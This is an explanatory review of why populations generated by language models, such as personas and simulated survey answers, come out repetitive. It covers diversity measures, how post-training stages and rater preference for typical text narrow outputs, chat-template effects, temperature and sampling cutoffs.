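# Homogeneity and template reuse in populations generated by language models

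## What a generated population is, and the ways its members can be alike

A generated population is a large set of texts that a language model writes and that should vary the way a real population does. A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The items may be personas (short descriptions of invented people), survey answers, training examples for another model, or test questions. *PersonaFactory* (2026) documents a bank of 743,010 personas from 177 countries, and Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI*, built a corpus of one million student profiles. Members of such sets are often alike, sometimes word for word and sometimes in ways that a reader notices only after reading several hundred of them.

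### Uses, and why they depend on variety

Surveys are the most disputed use. A researcher gives the model a persona, such as a 58-year-old nurse in Ohio, asks it a survey question, records the answer, and repeats this with thousands of other personas. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, counts several start-ups and hundreds of research papers behind this "silicon sampling", and remains baffled that anyone thinks it a good idea. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure on public trust in doctors and nurses that came from people simulated by Aaru, a New York start-up (New Statesman, 2026). A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research sees serious risks to validity when synthetic answers are used for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory checks (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey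 Research*).

A survey estimates how many people hold each view and how much groups differ, so simulated answers need more than a correct average. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated answers had plausible averages but the wrong variances. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and also made some answers look nearly universal. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Overall, their answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average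 answer.

*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) describes a system for user testing in which each persona has an age, a gender and an income. An agent controls a browser and carries out tasks on a website in that role, which gives a measure of how usable the site is. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, compared GPT's clicks with data from 3,431 real people in a simpler test, where participants look at an image of a page and click where they would go first. The distributions differed significantly in 53% of the tasks. All three work for a company that runs a user-research platform, so they have a stake in the result, though the human clicks came from tests that the platform's customers had run for their own purposes. Unusual users matter more than typical ones when the aim is to find out how a product fails. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues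 (2026), in *Persona Generators*, argue that rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the critical failures, and that a test population without them gives a false sense of robustness.

Training data need variety because a model learns little from the tenth version of the same example. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) give the example of a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, which learns only 50 categories from 1,000 paraphrases of 50 concepts. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote new problems from seed problems in GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems. Each seed had to yield 999 variants when 0.1% of the collection was used as seeds, but only nine when 10% was used. The resulting sets were about equal in size, and their measured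 diversity correlated with the performance of the models trained on them. This fits the argument, but the correlation can't isolate the effect of diversity because other things also change with the number of seeds. A bank of test questions also needs variety, since two questions with the same structure test the same skill twice.

Inspecting items one at a time cannot establish any of this. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines diversity as a property of a set, which a single object cannot have. If a profile is fluent, plausible and free of contradictions, a thousand copies of it would each pass the same inspection. For the persona bank in *PersonaFactory*, a judge model approved 95.5% of the candidate profiles, and a separate filter for near-copies and overfull demographic groups then removed 17,092 of the approved ones.

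More variety is not always better. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, point out that a user wants the same answer each time they ask for a sum, but a different one each time they ask for a riddle. For populations, the right amount of variety depends on the purpose. A simulated survey should contain as many quiet children who dislike maths as the real school does, which may be many, while a stress test needs at least one member of every kind, however rare.

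### How a model writes, and how to compare what it wrote

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) pictures all the possible outputs as a tree, in which each fork is a choice of token and each complete text is one path. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities along its path. Two texts generated from the same prompt start at the same fork with the same probabilities, so it is not surprising when they are similar.

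Temperature is a setting that changes those probabilities. It raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that after "Mia is a quiet student who loves" the model gives "art" a probability of 0.6, "music" 0.3 and "chess" 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The order is the same at every temperature, so "art" is always the most likely of the three.

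The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for answers that people or other judges prefer. A base model is one that has had only pretraining. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compare post-trained models with their base models and count any loss of variety as an effect of post-training.

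Programs compare wording by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters; "quiet student" is a word 2-gram. They compare meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the cosine similarity of two texts is the dot product of their arrows divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lingo and Chhajer use embeddings of 1,536 numbers and count two ideas as near-duplicates when their similarity exceeds 0.85. Another embedding model or threshold would give a different count.

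Entropy describes how evenly a population spreads over types. If type i has the share pᵢ, the entropy H is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The effective number, e^H, is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy. If 70 of 100 profiles are of one type and 10 are of each of three others, H is 0.94 and the effective number is 2.6, where an even split would give 4. The idea comes from ecology, where the types are species. In *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) recommend that language researchers adopt more of ecology's rigor. The recommendation is reasonable, because they found about 80 measures under more than 100 names in 188 papers that measured diversity.

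### Two meanings of "single-pass"

"Single-pass generation" covers two practices that usually go together but cause different faults. The first is having the model write a whole item in a single call (one request and one reply), with no later check. The second is writing each item without including any of the other items in the prompt.

When a model writes a whole item at once, the item may contradict itself. A long student profile may put a child in Grade 3 at the start and have her revising for university entrance by the end. To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues split the profile into five components and use a rule-based check that sends faulty components back. The model writes the components in order and can see the earlier ones as it writes.

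Writing each item in isolation risks repetition between items. Lingo and Chhajer asked a model for five exam questions, cleared the conversation, and did this 200 times. The first 30 batches covered a wide range of topics, but by about the fiftieth, the same question structures recurred with small changes. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50 batches. This rate depends heavily on the subject. In the same kind of test, it was only about 4% for sustainable packaging ideas.

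Checking a profile for contradictions does not stop it from repeating other profiles. A profile can pass through five components and a validator and still describe the same quiet child who loves art as many earlier profiles. Conversely, a model that writes fifty profiles in one long reply has the earlier ones in its context as it writes the later ones, but nothing checks any of them for consistency. Many procedures fall between these two. Paglieri and colleagues first have the model write brief sketches one after another, which settles how the people differ, and then expand each sketch separately and in parallel. CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), in *Consistently Wrong*, a research blog, describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that compared a two-stage method of this sort with a single prompt for a whole batch of respondents and with a procedure that builds the respondents in sequence.

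### Five levels of sameness

Two items can be the same in their exact text, nearly the same in wording, built on one template, alike in idea though not in words, or alike only in how they behave when someone puts them to use. Four invented profiles make the differences concrete:

- A: "Mia is a quiet student who loves art but struggles with maths"
- B: "Leo is a quiet student who loves music but struggles with maths"
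- C: "Ana is a shy pupil; drawing delights her, algebra does not"
- D: "Tom repairs bicycles after school and argues with referees"

Text is identical when the same profile, such as A, appears twice, character for character, and a computer can find these repeats. Wording is near-identical when the profiles describe the same person with only incidental changes, as with A and "Mia is a quiet student who loves art but has trouble with maths".

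A and B share a template, a skeleton of wording in which only some slots change. The name and the hobby differ, as they should between two people, so someone who reads B alone has no reason to object to it. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025), in its measure of lexical diversity, divides the number of different words two texts share by the number of different words in the two together. A and B share 10 words out of 14, or 0.71. With texts this short, a near-copy detector might well catch the pair. But a template can survive when most of the words change. "Omar is a loud boy who hates chess but excels at physics" shares only 4 words out of 20 with A (0.20), yet it plainly uses the same template.

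A and C both describe a shy child who likes art and finds maths hard, but their word overlap is only 2 out of 21, or 0.10. A and D, which are unrelated, overlap in 1 word out of 20, or 0.05. By this count, C is almost as far from A as D is. Lingo and Chhajer give a similar example, in which "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel" have no word in common but get nearly identical embeddings. People's judgments roughly match the embeddings. In a small study by Jain and colleagues, annotators decided whether pairs of model answers were meaningfully different. Their verdicts correlated at about 0.65 with word-based scores, about 0.8 with embedding-based scores, and 0.9 or more with the scores of model judges given task-specific instructions.

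Generated texts can vary in one respect while being alike in another, and the variety can hide the similarity. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) compared news articles written by people with versions generated by several older models. All but one of the models used a more varied vocabulary than the journalists, as measured by entropy, but all of them used a less varied set of grammatical constructions.

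The effective number also depends on the level, because somebody has to decide what counts as a type. As strings of characters, the four profiles are four types, and the effective number is 4. If A and B count as one type because they share a template, it falls to 2.8. It is also 2.8 if A and C count as one type because they share an idea, so you can't tell from the number which kind of sameness is present. With a broader notion of idea (quiet child, artistic, bad at maths), A, B and C all count as one type, and the effective number is 1.8.

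Shared behaviour can't be seen in the profiles. A and D describe very different children, but suppose a researcher has a model play both and asks them whether their teachers treat them fairly. If Tom, who argues with referees, agrees as politely as Mia does, the two profiles are in effect the same respondent. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this persona collapse. Responses can also be worded differently and still lead to the same results. When Kuric and colleagues ran their simulated click tests three times as a trial, the model produced different text on each run, but the measured results hardly changed in any of the twelve studies.

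## How training concentrates a model on a few typical answers

A base model can continue the opening of a story in many ways. Training it into an assistant usually makes this range much narrower, before anyone writes a prompt. Pretraining, example answers and rewards each affect the range differently.

### Learning from many authors, then from a few

Pretraining and the first part of post-training both adjust the model to reduce the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token of the training text. If an opening is followed by continuation i in a share qᵢ of the training texts that contain it, and the model gives that continuation probability pᵢ, the average is −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ. This is smallest when each pᵢ equals qᵢ, so a perfect learner would reproduce the variety of its training text exactly.

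Pretraining text comes from an enormous number of authors. Rios-Sialer points out that such collections still under-represent minorities, and that models then exaggerate whatever is dominant in them. But the pretraining rule itself does not favour one typical answer over the others.

Supervised fine-tuning, the first part of post-training, applies the rule to prompts paired with example answers. There may be millions of examples, but they come from very few writers, who are now often other models. A perfect learner would reproduce the variety of those few writers. Stories by language models often feature a lighthouse and a character called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

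Fine-tuning on examples doesn't always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the output of fine-tuned models was less varied than their target for some combinations of model and dataset and more varied for others. The choice of examples matters at least as much as the training method.

### How a reward sharpens the distribution

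In the next part of post-training, people or other models compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt. A reward model is trained to predict which answer they choose, and reinforcement learning then makes the answers it scores highly more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model, and in theory has the same optimum. Maximising the reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, so developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as a copy of the model from before this stage.

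For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability of answer y under the model in training, p_ref(y) its probability under the reference model, and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the p that maximises

Σ p(y)·r(y) − β·Σ p(y)·ln[p(y)/p_ref(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of departing from the reference. To find the optimum, define p\*(y) = p_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a little rearrangement, the expression above becomes β·ln Z minus β times the divergence of p from p\*. Since Z does not depend on p, the best choice is to make that divergence 0:

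p(y) = p\*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

If several answers earn the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative shares don't change. On this account, reward training should preserve the variety among equally good answers.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good answers do not in fact earn the same reward. They draw on psychological research in which people judge familiar, easily processed material to be truer and better. To model this, they write the reward as r(y) = r_true(y) + α·ln p_ref(y), where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. (They also include a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out.) The probability under a base model serves as the measure of typicality. Since exp(α·ln p_ref(y)/β) is p_ref(y) raised to the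 power α/β, the optimum becomes

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp(r_true(y)/β)

Suppose a reference model describes a quiet student with probability 0.5, a sporty one with 0.3 and a rebellious one with 0.2, and that all three profiles are equally good. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The cubes of the probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which sum to 0.160, so the new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of types falls from 2.8 to 1.9. The rebellious profile's probability falls by three quarters, even if no rater thought it worse than the others. The calculation is the same as for sampling at a temperature of 1/3, except that it applies to whole answers and training has built it into the model.

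Ordinary differences in reward can also concentrate a model on a few answers. With the same three profiles, no typicality bias, true rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and a β of 0.1, the shares become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. Narrowing after reward training therefore does not prove that raters favour typical text, so evidence for that has to come from the ratings.

### Do raters reward typical text?

The main test in *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They computed each answer's per-token probability under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and used logistic regression to test whether this predicted which answer the raters found more helpful.

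Among answers matched on correctness, the more typical answer was more likely to win. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the first base model and 0.65 with the second, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised the chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. A second analysis used all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, and estimated α at 0.46 and 0.49.

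A broader but cruder check covered 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. Five base models with no preference training gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, and agreement there was no lower than in the human-labelled summaries, so replacing human raters with a model may leave the bias in place. More ratings would not remove it either because, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes, even a reward that predicts the raters' choices perfectly can preserve their bias.

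The ratings support the direction of the effect, but they don't establish that it accounts for most of the narrowing. The answers were matched on correctness but not on clarity, completeness or tone, so some of what the regression attributes to typicality may be better quality that happens to accompany probable text. The derivation also uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression uses the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per unit of the average is only 0.0057 per unit of the total. With a β of 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, far from the 3 in the worked example. A smaller β or shorter answers would raise the exponent.

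### Where in post-training the variety goes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of diversity across the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage. All the copies they studied descend from one base model and have about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested questions. Their main measure of diversity was the average distance between the embeddings of the answers, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

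The Olmo 3 models were trained in three ways. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models, then from preference pairs, then by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The Instruct models went through the same kinds of stages, but their roughly 2.2 million example answers came from a broader set of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

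| Line | Example answers | Preference pairs (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct reach about the same low level of variety by different routes. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning began from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and training on the broader examples reduced that loss to 38%, the first figure reported for Instruct. Preference training then removed much of the variety again, whereas in Think there was little left to remove. Karouzos and colleagues explain that a pair of preferred and rejected answers has little effect on training when both are close to what the model usually writes.

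This helps explain earlier work that attributed the loss of diversity to a single stage. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the diversity of Tülu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, fell from 22.5% in its base model to 5.3% after DPO. If the Olmo results generalise, which stage reduces diversity depends on how the earlier stages left the model. But the Olmo results can't establish that the number of teachers is the cause, because Think and Instruct also differ in prompts, format and starting point.

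The effect of reinforcement learning on variety depends on the reward. RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the last stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's variety, as probability concentrated on the dominant way of reaching the right answer. RL-Zero's variety came with lower accuracy, as its models solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

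Training mostly reduces variety of meaning. When the Think model wrote stories, its score for varied wording rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, but the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues calculated from the embeddings that the effective number of distinct stories in 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety. None of the 15 tasks asked for personas or survey answers, but PRISM is probably the closest to a simulated survey and story writing the closest to a persona bank, and variety fell sharply on both.

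Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers suppressed this reasoning, the variety of answers hardly changed, apart from small rises in story writing and instruction following, although accuracy fell by as much as 32 percentage points on some tasks. The concentration is in the model's weights, so someone who generates personas cannot remove it by switching the reasoning off.

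Mixing the output of several models may not add much variety, because post-training can make different models' answers more alike. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 263 open-ended prompts to Olmo 3 and an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 at matching stages of training. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after the final reinforcement learning. The answers also came to share more wording and more sentence-level content. Sharpening towards typical text would have this effect if similar text is typical of both base models. However, the Allen Institute for AI developed both pipelines, so overlapping training data could also explain it.

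Layout and manner changed differently, with each model acquiring its own conventions during supervised fine-tuning, such as whether to use headers and how to open and close an answer. By the last stage, the two models differed more in these conventions than before, though their use of lists became more alike. Their vocabularies grew further apart in richness during DPO and then closer again. Combining two such assistants would therefore vary how profiles look and sound more than what they are about. Qiu and colleagues treat the base models only as a reference, because these needed three worked examples in the prompt before they would answer properly.

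### The chat format

Assistants receive their prompts inside a template, whose special markers show where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's reply should start. Every example in supervised fine-tuning has the same markers. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the markers themselves trigger the narrow behaviour. Without changing the models, they gave five post-trained models of up to about 8 billion parameters the same instructions both in the full template and as plain text.

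Plain text gave more varied output than the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 8B, the average distance between completions of one set of short stories was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, the researchers asked 1,024 times for a random news item. The headlines covered sports, health, politics and other subjects with the plain instruction, but were overwhelmingly about science with the template.

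To find out which part of the template matters, Yun and colleagues removed or replaced parts of it. Replacing the special markers with meaningless strings, or with ordinary words for "user" and "assistant", increased variety only a little. Variety was highest when only the instruction remained. They also found that the template lowered the entropy of the model's token choices early in the answer, so the first few words already limit the course the answer can take.

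Leaving out the chat template can restore some variety even though suppressing the reasoning restores none, because fine-tuning ties the assistant's behaviour to the template's markers. Without them, the model behaves somewhat more like its base version. But when the researchers fine-tuned one model with several formats, it did worse at mathematics and instruction-following if the format in use did not match the format in training. A service that accepts only chat messages adds the markers itself, so its customers cannot leave them out. The variety scores also include every answer, regardless of quality, so some of the extra variety may consist of answers that nobody would want.

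### Fewer distinct answers, or fewer bad ones

That last doubt applies to most comparisons between base models and assistants. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that random tokens are as diverse as text can be but useless. They propose dividing the number of valid answers that differ in meaning by the number of attempts. If a base model wrote 8 working programs in 32 attempts, all different, it would score 0.25. A preference-tuned model that wrote 30 working programs in 32 attempts, with only 12 different ones among them, would score 0.375, even though 18 of its 30 working programs would be repeats.

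Programs suit this idea because a computer can check them. The researchers wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, which specified the input but not what to do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task from models in the Llama and Tülu families. A program counted as valid if it ran without error and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on all the tests. For 100 story prompts, a language model scored the stories for quality and similarity.

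Preference-tuned models had less raw variety, measured by embedding-based scores for programs and by the judge's similarity ratings for stories. But they had more effective diversity than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at the valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the supervised fine-tuned ones. The preference-tuned models' advantage in effective diversity came from producing many more working programs.

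The pairwise version of the score for programs counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model that wrote 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken ones would score 0.52. The score for stories avoids this problem by multiplying dissimilarity by the quality of both texts, but it relies on a model to judge quality and similarity.

Karouzos and colleagues addressed the same dispute by measuring how much of the lost variety had consisted of errors. On six tasks with checkable answers, they compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained for instructions with strict format requirements, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. Both sides are therefore right about some tasks. On the second set of programming problems, nearly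 all the lost variety came from dropping wrong answers, while on the instructions with format requirements, the model mostly stopped giving correct answers that it used to give.

For a generated population, the answer depends first on whether the budget fixes the number of attempts or the number of acceptable profiles. With a fixed number of attempts, a model that seldom fails has a large advantage. But whoever builds a persona bank usually wants a fixed number of acceptable profiles and discards the rest, so repetition among the acceptable ones matters most. In the invented example, that favours the base model, whose 8 working programs were all different. Failing less often also gives little advantage when both models are assistants whose profiles nearly all pass inspection, as they did in PersonaFactory.

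Tests with 16 or 32 attempts per prompt are also weak evidence about diversity across ten thousand. A decisive experiment would apply the same validity check to a base model and its post-trained versions, then count the distinct valid profiles from each as the number of accepted profiles grows into the thousands. If the count levels off for the post-trained models but keeps rising for the base model, the narrowing is a real loss for anyone who needs a large population. If the post-trained models stay ahead throughout, their lower raw diversity mostly reflects fewer invalid profiles, and the finding by Shypula and colleagues extends to populations.

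Even that count would miss distorted proportions. In the worked example, a large sample contains quiet, sporty and rebellious students both before and after the sharpening, but their shares change. A simulated survey has to be checked against the shares in the real school, and neither a count of distinct answers nor the average distance between them makes that comparison.

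## Why sampling more, or at a higher temperature, brings back the same items

Those shares also determine how soon a population starts to repeat itself. People usually rerun the same prompt when they need more profiles and raise the temperature when they need more varied ones, but both steps help less than one might expect.

### Repeats among independent draws

Draws are independent when they all come from the same prompt and none affects another, as when a program sends one request a thousand times. If type i has probability pᵢ, a run of N draws misses it with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N. The expected number of different types is therefore

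Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

Suppose a model describes the same quiet, artistic child in 80% of its profiles and each of twenty other children in 1%. On average, 50 profiles would include about 9 of the 21 children, 100 would include about 14, and 300 would include about 20. If all 21 children were equally common, 50 profiles would include about 19.

Each additional draw is less likely to produce a new type. In this example, the probability is 0.12 for the 51st profile and 0.07 for the 101st. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on output diversity, cites a similar pattern in essays, where the variety added by each new text falls faster for models than for people. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the pattern in product ideas, where one list of ten fitness products is inventive, but lists from a hundred fresh sessions converge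 on the same needs and kinds of product.

The chance that two draws are of the same type is Σ pᵢ², which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* calls the collision probability. Since N draws form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of identical pairs is

N(N − 1)/2 × Σ pᵢ²

The collision probability in the example is 0.642, so 50 profiles contain about 790 identical pairs and 100 profiles about 3,200. Doubling the population roughly quadruples the repeats, so a small trial can show few or no repeats even when the full corpus has many. Suppose one pair of profiles in a million matches. A trial of 1,000 profiles then contains half a matching pair on average, and more often than not none. A corpus of one million contains about 500,000 matching pairs, so each profile matches about one other on average.

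If a model describes a certain kind of child once in 10,000 profiles on average, a sample of 10,000 profiles has a 63% chance of including at least one such child, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 profiles. If the rate is one in a billion, even a million profiles will almost certainly include none.

Real survey respondents answer independently and many still give the same answer, so independence is not itself the fault. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* therefore compares a model's collision probability, the chance that two of its answers match, with that of people from the same demographic group answering the same question. Before any fine-tuning on survey data, three of the four small models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 across three large surveys, meaning they would typically produce about two or three times as many matching pairs as the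 same number of people. The fourth model was close to the human level.

Independent draws have no way to avoid answers that have already come up. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that a second independent translation matched the first about 90% of the time. When the prompt included the first translation, the second almost never matched it. In later rounds, however, these sequential translations repeated earlier ones more often than the independent draws did. A sentence has few good translations, so 90% would be far too high an estimate of how often whole student profiles match.

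### What a higher temperature changes

Sampling at temperature 0 always selects the most likely token, and as the temperature grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). Between these extremes, the options stay in the same order of likelihood, so a temperature can produce the right amount of variety with the wrong shares. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a model gives six outcomes probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12%, 7%, 4% and 2%, while their true shares are 30%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 25% and 30%. At some temperature above 1, two draws from the model match each other as often as two draws from the real population do. But the sixth outcome, which is one of the two most common in reality, is still the model's rarest.

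That example applies the temperature to whole answers. Actual software applies it to one token at a time, and then a higher temperature can increase repeats. Suppose a model ends its answer immediately with probability 0.4 and otherwise continues with one of 100 equally likely endings. Two answers match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² × 0.01, or about 0.16. A very high temperature brings the choice between stopping and continuing close to 50:50 and leaves the endings equally likely. The probability of a match then rises to about 0.25, because the short answer, which has only one version, becomes more common.

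Experiments on stories and other open-ended tasks give mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for models from the Olmo family. Only the supervised fine-tuned model changed appreciably: the similarity score among its own stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9. This fits the evidence that later post-training sharpens the distribution further. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) went higher, to 2.0, with 15 samples per prompt, and found that raising the temperature increased measured diversity. Having the model reason in a mixture of languages at 1.0 gave about as much diversity as reasoning in English at 2.0.

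Eldan and Li used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the children's stories in *TinyStories* (2023). They found that even a high temperature gave a very repetitive dataset, so they put random words and plot features into each prompt. The stories were still repetitive. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues found "once upon a time" in 59% of the TinyStories stories and "there was a little" in 28%, and traced the most overused phrases to nearly identical first sentences.

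### Where the usable words are in the ranking

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, looked for the cause in the probabilities from which the software draws each token. One of their examples is a request to GPT-5.5 for a random city in the world. Thousands of cities would have been acceptable, but at the default settings the great majority of its answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", whether or not it had access to the user's earlier chats.

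The paper defines validity as the total probability that a model gives to acceptable answers. Diversity is the effective number of acceptable answers, e^H, divided by the number that exist, with H calculated over the acceptable answers only. For example, four acceptable answers with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have a diversity of 0.64. Only an even spread scores 1, which is the right target for picking a random city but not for simulating a survey.

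Most samplers discard the lower part of the ranked list of tokens before drawing, to avoid invalid ones. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, whose benefits researchers dispute, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. All three cut the list at some rank, so they work well only if the valid tokens rank above the invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this property order calibration.

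To test for it, they took an unfinished answer, added each candidate token in turn, and let the model complete each text with its most likely tokens. A judge model then scored each text from 1 to 10 for grammar, sense and overall quality, and they set the threshold for a valid token at 9. In one set of examples, the unfinished answer was a very short story that began with the token "In". The top-ranked next token, "2045", led to a story that scored 10. The token at rank 507, which turned the opening into "Inebriated", also led to a 10, while the Chinese token at rank 508 led to a 5. "Eco-Station" at rank 10,002 and "Darth" at rank 35,007 led to good stories, but "gone" at rank 23,606 did not.

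With such a list, every cutoff is a compromise between precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that remain possible. When the researchers moved the cutoff down one list as far as rank 80,000, precision fell steeply near the top, while recall was still rising slowly far down the list. They then followed the branches over three successive tokens, trying 100 candidates from the top 1,000 at each step, which makes a million branches. Over ten such runs, with prompts for stories, jokes, poems and similar texts, the best available compromise worsened from the first token to the second and again from the second to the third, even though the researchers allowed a different cutoff at every point.

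Larger models had a somewhat better trade-off between validity and recall overall. This comparison covered some of the study's 14 models, from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families in nine sizes. When at least 80% of the kept tokens had to be valid, recall was low and did not rise steadily with size. Each figure averages only three prompts and positions, so some of the unevenness may be noise.

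The judge is the weakest part of this evidence. It agreed with human labels on about 81% of 100 test texts, and GPT-5.4 agreed with it only 73% of the time. If a judge mislabels a fifth of the tokens, even a perfectly ordered list will look somewhat mixed. Completing each text with the most likely tokens seems to matter less, because sampling ten completions for each token instead hardly changed the curves.

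### How small losses multiply

A sampler can produce a text only if the cutoff keeps every one of its tokens. The share of valid texts it can produce is therefore the product of the shares of valid continuations it keeps at each step. If it keeps 90% at each of 50 steps, it can produce 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the valid texts.

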